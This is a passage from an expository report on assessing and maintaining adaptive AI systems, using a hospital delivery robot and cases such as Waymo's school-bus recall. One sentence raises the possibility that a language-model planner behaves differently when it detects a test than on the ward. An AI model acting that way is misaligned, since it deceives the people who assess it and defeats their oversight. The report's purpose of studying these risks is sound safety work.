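The same record shows that the effect of taking a sample has changed. Sampling used to drain the battery from half charge to its reserve, and now drains it from full charge to half.

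### Why a lost ability is harder to find

Nayyar and colleagues' assessor chooses its queries by comparing the old model with a short record of the robot's recent behaviour. If the robot has done something that was impossible under the old model, one of the old preconditions must no longer apply. The assessor marks that precondition as unknown and queries the robot about it. A new ability therefore appears in the record the first time the robot uses it.

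The record may never show that the system has lost an ability. Suppose an update stops the hospital robot from entering a lift with more than 15 kg in its drawer. The planner accounts for this limit and always sends heavier loads by another route, so the record contains those trips but no failures.

Nayyar and colleagues therefore look for detours. They set the system to always find the plan with the fewest steps, and they compute the shortest plan that the old model allows for the same trip. If the old model's plan has five steps and the robot took eight, the robot can no longer do something it could do before. The assessor compares the two plans from the beginning, finds the first action in the old plan that the robot did not take, and queries every entry for that action.

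This inference depends on the planner being optimal and on the planner and the assessor judging plans by the same measure. The hospital robot chooses routes by time, so a longer plan at three in the afternoon may only mean that visitors have filled the main corridor. The assessor would need the robot's corridor times to compare plans fairly. A planner based on a language model may take detours for no good reason. Its detours are then poor evidence that it has lost an ability, and the assessor has to query the ability directly.

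### What the shortcut saves and what it misses

Nayyar and colleagues tested their method on six domains from the International Planning Competition. In each, they used the competition's model as the true model of the changed system and randomly altered its entries to make an "old" model. The assessor received the old model and one record of ten steps. The table gives the average number of queries when half the entries had changed. For assessment from scratch, it gives the number of queries the earlier method needed to reach the same accuracy.

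| Domain | Entries in the model | Queries from scratch | Queries starting from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 50 | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

The method reduced queries most for the biggest model, where it used about a fifth as many. The number of queries also rises with the amount of change, so a small update takes few queries to assess, which suits a robot with monthly releases.

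The shortcut is less accurate than assessment from scratch, which always produces a completely correct model if it runs to the end. The shortcut's model was nearly correct in Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of entries had changed. When more than half had changed, it was at least 70% correct in five of the six domains, and its accuracy never fell below 50%, even when every entry had changed. In a model with 402 entries, 70% accuracy would leave about 120 entries wrong.

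The errors come from entries that the assessor never queried. It finds the right value for any entry it queries, but it queries only those that the ten-step record makes suspicious and leaves the rest at their old values. An accuracy score also counts every entry equally, so a model that scores 99% can still be unsafe to rely on if one of its wrong entries has the drawer staying locked while the robot moves. A hospital could reasonably use the shortcut for most of the model and require direct queries for every entry that a safety property depends on, whatever the record shows.

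Random changes also differ from real updates, which tend to alter related things together, so the method could do better or worse on real updates than it does in the table. Nayyar and colleagues do not say how much change should lead an engineer to give up the shortcut and start from scratch.

The method makes four assumptions that a hospital would have to check.

| Assumption | How the hospital robot could violate it |
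|---|---|
| The same action in the same state always has the same result | The drawer jams once in 200 attempts |
| The state is fully observable | Nobody has recorded that the patient in room 9 is confused |
| The robot can answer queries in a simulator | The simulated lift doors stay open longer than the real ones |
| The list of facts is still adequate after the change | The new version refuses to enter dim corridors, and no fact describes the light |

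Errors in the simulator are a particular problem because they produce a description that seems reliable but does not match the real robot. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest formally verifying the simulators. They also mention that a system with its own internal simulator could answer queries without an external one. The resulting model would be the system's assessment of itself, which a hospital should not accept as independent evidence. If the planner is a language model that behaves differently when it detects a test, its answers in any simulator may differ from its behaviour on the ward.

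### Uncertain outcomes and readable descriptions

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) removed the first of these assumptions in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*. Their assessor learns the possible outcomes of each capability and the probability of each outcome. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (2025) continues this work for black-box systems that include foundation models, and uses a tree search to choose the test tasks.

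Assessment takes more runs when an action's result is probabilistic. If an action always has the same result, an assessor can settle a question about it with one query. If the robot opens a certain door in 90% of attempts, an engineer needs roughly 385 attempts to estimate that rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. An assessor can use each run for several purposes but still has to repeat runs. Rare failures are as hard to measure here as in the section on testing.

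The description also has to suit its reader. A model that lists "drive", "load" and "unload" with their preconditions is useful to an engineer, but a nurse thinks in terms of whole deliveries. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) describes an algorithm that finds higher-level capabilities and states when each one applies and what it changes. One such capability for the hospital robot might be "bring a sealed medicine from the pharmacy to a room, if the drawer is empty and the medicine needs no refrigeration". In the paper's user study, people found higher-level capabilities easier to understand and reason with than the system's basic actions.

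The experiments used game simulators in which every action had a fixed result, and the comparison was with a weak baseline, a list of basic actions. The study is good evidence about the form a description should take, but it did not test whether people who read one use a robot more safely.

### What behaviour reveals in principle

All these methods assume that a system's behaviour contains enough information to build a useful model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is true for sufficiently capable agents. Any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of many-step goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions, and an outsider can recover this knowledge from its choices alone.

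The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an engineer wants to know what probability the hospital robot assigns to a lift arriving within a minute. She has the robot commit, with its first action, to one of two goals for its next 20 calls, either that the lift arrives within a minute at most k times or that it does so more than k times. A capable robot chooses the more likely one. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 17 and "at most k" from 18 onwards, it is acting as if the probability were about 0.9. The engineer does not need access to the planner's code or weights.

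Let p be the true probability of an event, n the number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for an event with probability 0.9 is about 0.064, so the estimate is fairly good. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. A capable robot may therefore have learned nothing about a hazard that arises once in 1,000 trips, and an assessor could not tell from its choices whether it has learned about the hazard.

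Richens and colleagues also ran a small experiment in a random simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals. The theorem does not extend to an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action. They prove that such an agent's choices need not contain any information about the probabilities of moving between states.

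The original proof requires a deterministic agent that can observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both requirements, but its agents must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, and its error bound is looser. Cifuentes acknowledges that in his proof for agents with limited observation, the best strategy after the first action is to move at random, which works only because the goals have no deadline. He notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. This matters for a hospital robot because nearly everything it does has a deadline.

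Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works in its present patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models fit all the observations but make different predictions for the new patients. The recovery rates below follow from the equations in the paper.

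| | Present patients, under either model | New patients, under model A | New patients, under model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned model A will give the new patients treatment 1, and one that has learned model B will give them treatment 0. No number of records from the current patients could show which model an AI has learned.

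If the new condition was already common among the observed cases, an outsider can sometimes prove that the AI will not make a particular decision. Observations from several different settings narrow the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows only that something has changed and not how, an outsider cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data.

The theorems are compatible because Richens and colleagues give the agent new goals in fixed surroundings, while Bellot and colleagues change the surroundings and keep the goal fixed. For the hospital, this suggests that an engineer can learn a good deal from a thorough assessment on one ward about how the robot will handle new deliveries there, but much less about how it will handle the same deliveries elsewhere. Before confused patients move into rooms 20 to 24, an engineer should change the room plan in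 the simulator and query the robot there, because old records may not show what it will do. Both results also assume that the agent is competent at its task, which may not be true of a robot that needs assessment.

### Whether non-experts can write the limits

Users might help decide what a system is allowed to do, as well as read about its abilities. Engineers usually write the safety constraints, but they are few and busy, and users such as nurses know things about a ward that no engineer does.

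*Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) studied how people without programming skills could write safety rules for an educational AI that chooses hints for students. The system needs a rule for when each hint is safe to give, because a misleading hint does harm. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The paper points out that many unsafe actions are obvious to anyone. For example, people don't need training in child psychology to see that a band known for explicit lyrics is wrong for a child's birthday party.

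Mandel and colleagues' first interface showed a worker one situation and one proposed action and asked whether the action was safe in that situation. The results were surprisingly poor. They cared mainly about precision, the share of actions marked safe that actually are safe, because the AI may act on every wrong "yes". If nurses approved 200 combinations of room and load for the hospital robot and 190 were safe, the precision would be 95% and the robot would have permission for ten unsafe deliveries.

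Mandel and colleagues tried several ways to improve the workers' answers. One was to include an action that could never be right, such as a message congratulating the worker on having only a few questions left, and to exclude anyone who approved it. Another was to require a written explanation for every "yes" but not for a "no", so that a careless worker would find it easier to say "no". Filtering workers and asking for explanations in these ways produced better results than the baseline.

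A second interface, which needed no programming, let workers write a rule for one action that covered many situations at once, and showed them the rule's consequences almost immediately. Workers were much more efficient with it, and precision was better than with separate cases.

These results are encouraging for a hospital, but education experts had already written the hints, and the researchers had already decided which features of a situation the workers would see. A nurse who writes "never open the drawer near a confused patient" has the right idea, but an engineer still has to turn her rule into one about rooms. The approach also makes permission harder to give than refusal, a useful bias that the hospital could copy.

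Studies of home automation give similar evidence about configuring a system. *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* (Ur et al., 2014) found in a test with 226 people that inexperienced users quickly learned to write rules of the form "if this happens, do that". But *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) found that people interpreted the same rule inconsistently and made mistakes when they tried to produce a given behaviour. This could easily happen on a ward. A nurse who writes "when visiting hours start, drive slowly" probably means until they end, but a program might slow the robot only for the trip under way when they start.

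### What drivers believe about their cars

A correct description helps only if it changes what people believe, and driver assistance shows how hard that is. Several carmakers sell systems that steer and control speed while the driver must keep watching the road. In *What's in a name?*, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five of these systems, giving them only the names. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four.

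Experience does not necessarily correct such beliefs. IIHS later surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, and reported in 2022 that 53% of those using General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. None of the three systems could drive without supervision. The survey did not observe how people drove, and people who buy different cars may differ in other ways. Still, the gap between products suggests that a system's name, marketing and design affect what people believe about it, and that months of trouble-free use can strengthen a false belief.

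A nurse who has watched the hospital robot succeed many times will go on expecting an ability after an update removes it, and a paragraph in the release notes will not change that. The system should warn her when she requests something it can no longer do. For example, if the robot can no longer take more than 15 kg in a lift and she orders 18 kg of linen for another floor, the request screen could display "Too heavy for the lift since Tuesday's update. Send in two trips?" The comparison of old and new models by Nayyar and colleagues supplies the sort of information such a message needs, because it identifies what has changed.

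The screen should also distinguish what the robot cannot do from what nobody has checked. An assessor that leaves unqueried entries at their old values does not do this by itself, so the engineers would have to keep a list of what it has confirmed since the update.

### Whether assessment burdens the wrong person

A sceptic could object that the repeated checks Srivastava and Fainekos propose require users to do the hardest part of an engineer's job, when they are the people least able to do it. If nurses spent 30 seconds reading about the robot's abilities before each of its 100 daily deliveries, they would lose 50 minutes a day that they need for patients, and most of them would stop reading after a week.

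Defenders of the approach can answer that the assessor is a program that chooses the queries, runs them in the simulator and compares the responses, so it could work overnight without a nurse taking part. Verma and colleagues hope that it would let a layperson assess a system without relying on experts who understand its internal workings.

The answer reduces the labour of assessment, but specialists still have to build the simulator, write the programs that detect each fact, and choose facts that matter for safety. A nurse can supply a fact that engineers overlooked, such as which patients tend to open drawers, but cannot be expected to notice that a fact about the robot's radio is missing. If only users choose the vocabulary, the description will be readable but may omit a condition that causes an accident.

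Srivastava warned that makers could blame accidents on poor training. With a query tool, they could instead blame the nurse for not asking. The hospital can guard against this by having the robot's request screen apply the query results automatically and block any task that the current model rules out. The nurse would then have nothing to read unless her order conflicts with the model or depends on something nobody has checked.

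Used this way, query-based assessment is more like a low-brake-fluid warning lamp than its critics fear. But the brake engineer knew all the important faults before the car was sold. If a robot only carries listed items between listed rooms, a hospital and a manufacturer could probably agree on a list of facts that covers nearly all the important faults. But if the robot accepts any typed request, a nurse may ask for something that involves facts outside the list, and the assessor would have no basis for a warning.

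## Maintaining and updating the system after release

Mechanics help keep a car safe for years by checking it against a design its engineers approved. The hospital robot's wheels and brakes have such a design, but the corridor times it learns do not, and its software changes every month, so its maintainers need something else to check the learned times and software against.

### The jobs a mechanic does

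Conventional maintenance involves detecting wear, diagnosing faults by comparing the system with a known design, and repairing parts to match that design. When the design itself is faulty, the manufacturer warns every owner.

A technician can measure the robot's brake pads and replace any that are thinner than a stated limit, but learned data has no equivalent limit. A stored travel time of 95 seconds for a corridor is wrong if the trip now takes 40, even though 95 is within the permitted range of 20 to 120 seconds. The technician can discover this only by timing a trip, so the most useful warning sign is how long ago the robot last timed the corridor.

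Diagnosis is harder because the fault may lie in the machine, the software, the learned data or the building. Suppose the robot keeps stopping outside the linen store. The technician can copy its learned data to a second robot of the same model and send it down the corridor. If the second robot also stops, the first robot's hardware is probably sound. She then clears the second robot's learned data and repeats the trip. If the stops end, the learned data caused them, and if they continue, she should check the software and the corridor. The same test works for a neural network's weights, but it shows only that the weights are at fault, not which ones to change.

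Engineers can repair a system's learned data by restoring the copy they saved at the last assessment. That copy may be out of date; for example, data saved in March will not include a building wing that opened in May. Updating the software instead, while keeping the learned data, can leave a fault in place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in a system's learned account of its surroundings can persist through updates.

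Even an ordinary repair can invalidate safety evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists changes to hardware and calibration among those that can alter both ability and risk. If a technician fits tyres with less grip, the robot needs more room to stop than its monitor allows for. The technician should therefore repeat the braking test before the robot returns to the wards.

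A supplier should warn every hospital about a fault in shared software. A fault in one robot's learned data may be unique to that robot, but every robot of the same model uses the routine that produced it. For example, a robot might record that a short corridor takes 110 seconds to cross because it always meets the same linen trolley there at seven in the morning. Other robots of that model would make the same kind of error if something regularly blocked their way. The supplier should therefore warn hospitals about the routine and search the saved data of all its robots for similar cases.

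### Whether support loses its economies of scale

Srivastava and Fainekos argued that robots that adapt to their own hospitals would lose the economies of scale that pay for garages and recalls. Remote updates are the best evidence against this argument. In November 2025 Waymo corrected a fault in how its driverless cars behaved near school buses. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in 13 days, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Ordinary recalls leave many cars unrepaired, but Waymo owned every car, so it did not have to persuade anyone to visit a dealer.

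A supplier can also make every copy safer before a repair is ready by narrowing the conditions in which the whole fleet operates, which a garage cannot do. Waymo's software could let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps in all affected vehicles by April 20, 2026, while it was still developing the remedy.

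But remote updates spread faults as efficiently as repairs, so a bad release can reach every robot overnight, unlike a badly fitted brake pad, which endangers one car.

When robots learn after release, maintenance benefits less from economies of scale because diagnosing a fault may help only one customer. If an engineer needs 40 hours to trace a fault that 500 robots share, the work comes to less than five minutes per robot, but if the fault exists only in one robot's weights, the hospital or the supplier has to pay for all 40 hours. Collecting data from the fleet can show the supplier which robot is unusual, but it does not remove this cost.

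The loss is therefore real for what each robot learns by itself, but small for anything the supplier can copy, compare and restore. A supplier can reduce the loss by collecting data from all hospitals and training one new version for them all, but a fault learned from one hospital's data may then spread to the rest.

### Recording the baseline and watching for drift

Drift is a difference between what a system does now and what it did when engineers last assessed it. To detect drift, the hospital needs a record of the assessed system. This should include the software version, the learned data, the map, the room list, the monitor's settings and the parts fitted. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the software or the weights have changed. Checksums are less useful for data that is supposed to change, because they will differ every day.

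Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs, propose treating drift as a distance. Let B be the set of states that the assessment covered and S(t) the state of the system at time t. Then

Δ(t) = the smallest distance from S(t) to any state in B,

which is zero while the system stays within what its assessors covered. For a system that goes on learning, they would measure the distance from a range of changes approved in advance. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate Δ as a single number, so in practice engineers monitor several signals that stand in for it. The table applies their four kinds of drift to the hospital robot, with illustrative signals.

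| What drifts | Signal | Response that Eide and Holt propose |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Checksum of the planner; corridor times outside their range | Restrict the robot and reassess it |
| Its abilities | Results on a fixed set of simulated orders each night | Restrict the robot and reassess it |
| Its work on the wards | Calls for help, late deliveries, sudden stops | Restrict the robot and reassess it |
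| The surroundings | More visitors, moved wards, new floor surfaces | Reassess for the new conditions or revise the operating conditions |

The last row is useful because a robot that has not changed may still be operating in conditions that its safety evidence does not cover. Eide and Holt would not reduce the robot's authority for gradual changes in those conditions, since the robot is not at fault. This seems too lenient. If the hospital gradually moves confused patients into ordinary rooms, the hospital should keep the drawer shut in those rooms until the reassessment is complete, much as Waymo tightened its weather limits before it had a remedy.

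Eide and Holt also want a system's authority to depend on its worst confirmed behaviour, because a good average can hide a rare collapse. They set a single low reading aside until a second reading or an inspection confirms it. Without this step, one false low score would permanently limit a robot's authority. If a sensor fault makes one reading in 1,000 wrong, and the robot produces one reading a day, there is a 67% chance of at least one false low score within three years. After a successful reassessment, the old score no longer counts, but the failure that caused it becomes a compulsory test.

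Each signal needs an alarm threshold, and changes in common events can be detected sooner than changes in rare ones. Suppose the robot normally calls for help on 2% of its deliveries, or 14 times a week. An alarm set at 22 calls in a week would go off by chance about once every eight months. If the true rate rose to 3%, the alarm would go off after about two weeks on average. A rise in wrong-room deliveries from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 would be much harder to detect, because there would still be only about one every 50 days. The hospital therefore has to watch for signs that precede a wrong delivery, such as a wristband scan that does not match the order, although some faults will give no such sign.

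### From a proposed change to a way back

Before an update, engineers compare the new version with the recorded baseline and work out which evidence the change affects. They then repeat the affected tests and proofs, and reassess any abilities the change may have altered. If they can show that most of the old evidence still applies, they don't have to restart the delivery count with every release.

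Suppliers should release the new version in stages, because tests will miss some faults. The table is based on a supplier with ten robots, each making 100 deliveries a day. The supplier installs the update on one robot for a week, during which it makes 700 deliveries.

| True rate of a new fault | Chance that it appears on one robot within the week | Expected bad deliveries in a week if all ten robots had the update |
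|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 0.7 |

Running a release on one robot for a week protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. The choice of robot also matters, because a robot in a quiet hospital with wide corridors would expose few patients to a bad release but might never encounter the situation in which the release fails.

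Being able to reverse an update requires keeping the previous version, with its learned data and settings, and practising the return before anyone needs it. An update may convert the corridor times to a new format that the old software cannot read. The old version may also lack a rule that the wards now depend on, such as the ban on opening the drawer in rooms 20 to 24. Restoring it also brings back every fault that the update corrected. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which version is safe to return to, and check that choice whenever the wards change.

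### A change-control plan for the robot

If each significant update needs a new approval, a manufacturer may delay improvements or combine them into large releases that are hard to test. A change-control plan avoids this by stating in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will check each one. The US medical device regulator's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) describes the most developed version. A later final version (FDA, August 2025) keeps the same structure.

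The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance each should achieve. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, including changes that the software makes automatically as it learns.

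A manufacturer that departs from the plan loses this permission. If it cannot follow the plan's methods or meet its pass marks, it needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. FDA says a deviation would generally make the device illegal to sell, although the guidance is not binding. It also recommends that manufacturers tell users that updates may change how the device performs, and describe each change once it is made.

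A robot that only carries supplies is probably not a medical device, so the FDA would not review a plan for it. A hospital could still require one in its contract. The draft below uses illustrative figures and combines the description of modifications with the protocol.

| Change | Limits | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor times that the robot learns | 20 to 120 seconds; measured within the last 30 days | Automatic, before each use | Use 70 seconds and report the corridor |
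| Monthly release of the planner | Same tasks, tools and users | No safety violation in the plans for 30,000 past orders; engineers examine every changed plan; one week on one robot with no wrong-room delivery and at most 21 calls for help | Return to the previous release |
| Retrained detector that slows the robot near people | Same cameras and scanners | Recorded trips from three hospitals that supplied no training data; the detector misses no more people than the first approved version did | Keep the present detector |
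| New corridor on the map | Slope up to 3%; at least 1.2 metres wide | A technician measures it and supervises ten trips | Keep the corridor closed to the robot |

This plan does not cover changes to the monitor or the brakes, new kinds of load, free-text requests or a different language model, so each of these needs a new assessment.

The impact assessment has to consider the changes together, because a new planner release may choose the new corridor more often, on slopes where the detector has little data. The assessment should also include how weak some of the checks are. A release that raised the rate of calls for help from 2% to 3% would stay within the one-week limit more than half the time, so the weekly alarm has to stay on after every robot has the release.

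The table compares the detector with the first approved version because small declines between versions can add up. If each monthly version were compared only with the one before and allowed to miss 2% more people, the detector could pass every comparison and still miss about 27% more people after a year. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks FDA clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a plan, the FDA requires the comparison to use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan.

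This kind of plan suits changes that engineers can describe in advance. Such a plan would be difficult to write for a robot whose users expect new abilities every month, because "improve the planner" doesn't specify how much the planner may change or what standard it must meet.

### What European and UN rules require

Three other sets of rules deal with the same problem. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to road vehicles, the EU AI Act covers AI systems, and the EU Machinery Regulation covers machines, including mobile robots.

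| Rule | When a change needs new approval | What the maker can settle in advance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | The update affects something that the vehicle's approval covers | The process for managing updates | In force since January 2021; compulsory for all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change affects compliance, or the intended purpose changes | Changes to a learning system that the provider defined at its first assessment | In force, but with the main high-risk duties postponed |
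| EU Machinery Regulation | An unplanned change creates a hazard or raises a risk, and so requires new protective measures | The intended development of the machine's behaviour, which the first risk assessment must include | Applies from January 20, 2027 |

Regulation 156, which the United States does not apply, has the most practical requirements for updates. A manufacturer must show that it can identify the software on each vehicle, determine whether an update affects safety or the vehicle's approval, and inform the user. If a remote update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. But the regulation defines an update as a package that installs a new version, so it seems largely not to cover changes that a vehicle makes through its own learning.

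The AI Act comes closest to the FDA's approach. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and documented them. Changes to the robot's corridor times could qualify if the provider stated their range in advance. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found it much less clear which changes qualify when agents adapt by accumulating memory or adjusting to feedback. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is a legal analysis, not a court ruling, and they note that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on such changes by early 2026.

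Providers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. The law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess any system that performs a safety function and whose behaviour continues to evolve through machine learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Learned corridor times would not normally serve a safety function, but a detector that determines when the robot brakes would, so a supplier has a strong reason to keep learning out of the detector.

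All these rules depend on someone recognising that a change matters, so none would help if a supplier wrongly judged an update to be harmless.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the NHTSA recall filing, the feature caused no problems until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while children were still crossing or boarding.

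The update changed a prediction that another feature relied on. Together, the new prediction and that feature overrode the rule about school buses, even though the update had not changed the rule itself. Engineers could easily have missed this if they had retested only the parts they changed, so a release needs tests of every important safety property.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA (2025) noted that the cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. Waymo decided on a special update on October 30 and had installed it on every affected car by November 17, eight weeks after the first event. Returning to the release before August 20 might have ended the behaviour sooner, but it would also have removed any other improvements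 made since.

Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall on December 10, after the repair was complete.

A school district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo's 20th citation in Austin came after the company said it had fixed the problem (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), and districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

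One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children on January 12, 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

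The November update had removed one reason for the car to move, but a wrong answer from a person led to the same danger. Fixing the cause its engineers had found was not enough, so Waymo would have had to keep the fault open until the car satisfied the safety property, "the car never passes a bus while its stop arm is out". Waiting for a bus takes a minute or two, so a car that suspects a school bus could also require stronger evidence to move than to stay stopped.

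After one of the later violations, Waymo told an Austin television station that its performance had materially improved since the update and that its cars injure pedestrians in far fewer crashes than human drivers do. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quoted this statement and criticised the company for continuing to put schoolchildren in avoidable danger after repeated failed fixes. A low overall injury rate does not show that a particular fault has been fixed. Human drivers do set a poor standard here, though, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12.

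On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

The absence of further citations is fairly good evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall filing fell within 51 days, or about one every four days. At that rate, several months without one would be extremely unlikely, even excluding the summer holidays. It is not proof, because a citation requires a camera on the bus and a report to the police, and because the number of cars near schools may have changed. The inquiry will have to determine whether the software improved or the cars encountered fewer buses.

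### When the supplier retires the model

A software agent often depends on a language model that another company hosts. The agent's developer requests the model by name. Some names refer to whichever version is current, so the model can change while the developer's program stays the same. Other names refer to a fixed version, which remains available until the supplier retires it. After that, requests fail or go to a replacement model.

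OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave ChatGPT users 15 days to find a replacement. Developers whose programs connect to the models through OpenAI's API kept their access for the time being, with no deadline yet. A hospital therefore needs to know which kind of access its supplier has.

If the delivery robot's planner used such a model, replacing the model would invalidate nearly all previous tests of the planner's output. The evidence for a separate plan validator, the runtime monitor and the brakes would remain valid. The new model might be better on average and still interpret some orders differently, for example by treating "the day room" as a destination when the nurse meant a place to avoid.

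When another company retires a model that exists only on its own computers, the supplier also loses the ability to return to that model. A supplier with its own copy of the old planner could switch back within minutes. A model with openly available weights avoids this problem if the supplier keeps a copy and can run it, but the supplier then has to maintain the old model itself and deal with any security weaknesses that a successor would have corrected.

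The hospital can detect an unannounced replacement of the model by sending it the same 200 stored orders every night and comparing the rooms, routes and drawer openings in the plans. If ordinary variation changes two plans on a typical night, ten changes would be hard to explain by chance. The supplier should then stop using the model for real deliveries until engineers find the cause.

The notice period for an announced retirement has to be at least as long as the reassessment. If testing a successor takes ten weeks and the notice is 15 days, the hospital will have no assessed planner for about eight weeks. During that time it could use porters, or a simple search planner that handles only the listed deliveries, provided engineers have kept that planner's map and tests up to date.

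## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

The hospital robot's supplier now has test results, proofs, a runtime monitor and a change-control plan. Somebody has to decide whether these justify letting the robot carry medicine. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its claim is what should be true of the system. The evidence includes test results and proofs, and the argument explains why they support the claim. The assumptions are facts the argument relies on without proving.

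### A short safety case for the robot

Suppose the supplier claims that, on the listed wards and tasks, the robot releases a medicine in the wrong room on fewer than one delivery in 100,000. This error happens only if the robot goes to the wrong room and its drawer opens there. As in the section on testing, the supplier gets the claimed limit by multiplying two illustrative limits, one wrong room in 1,000 deliveries and one missed scan in 100.

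| Branch of the argument | Assumption | Evidence fixed before release | Evidence to renew in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order names the patient's present room | Staff record moves promptly | None | Monthly audit of orders against beds |
| The plan unloads the medicine only in that room | Room numbers on the map match the doors | Proof of the plan validator | Check of every plan; check of the map after building work |
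| The robot stops in the room it planned to reach | Landmarks stay where they were | Bench tests of the scanners | Position trials after ward changes and updates |
| The drawer opens only for the right patient | Patients wear their own wristbands | Proof of the lock program; 299 trial scans | Monthly check of wristbands; count of mismatched scans |

The evidence in the third column remains valid until the supplier changes the part or program it covers. Every branch also depends on facts about the hospital that somebody has to keep checking, and the first branch depends on those facts alone. An approval based on this case is therefore only as up to date as the latest audit.

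The argument in the table has a gap because the robot may carry up to five items in one drawer. When a nurse scans the right wristband in room 12, the drawer opens and she can also reach a medicine meant for room 30. If she leaves it in room 12, the claim fails on that delivery even though all four branches hold. The supplier could fit a separate lock for each item, or the hospital could limit each medicine round to one patient.

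### Why adaptive systems need an explicit argument

*A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) argued that safety cases might suit adaptive systems better than prescriptive standards such as DO-178B, the earlier version of aviation's software standard. A prescriptive standard lists the evidence a developer must produce but leaves the claims and the argument unstated. This works in conservative fields, where each revision can include the lessons of earlier systems, but in a fast-moving field the technology changes before developers have gained the experience that a standard needs.

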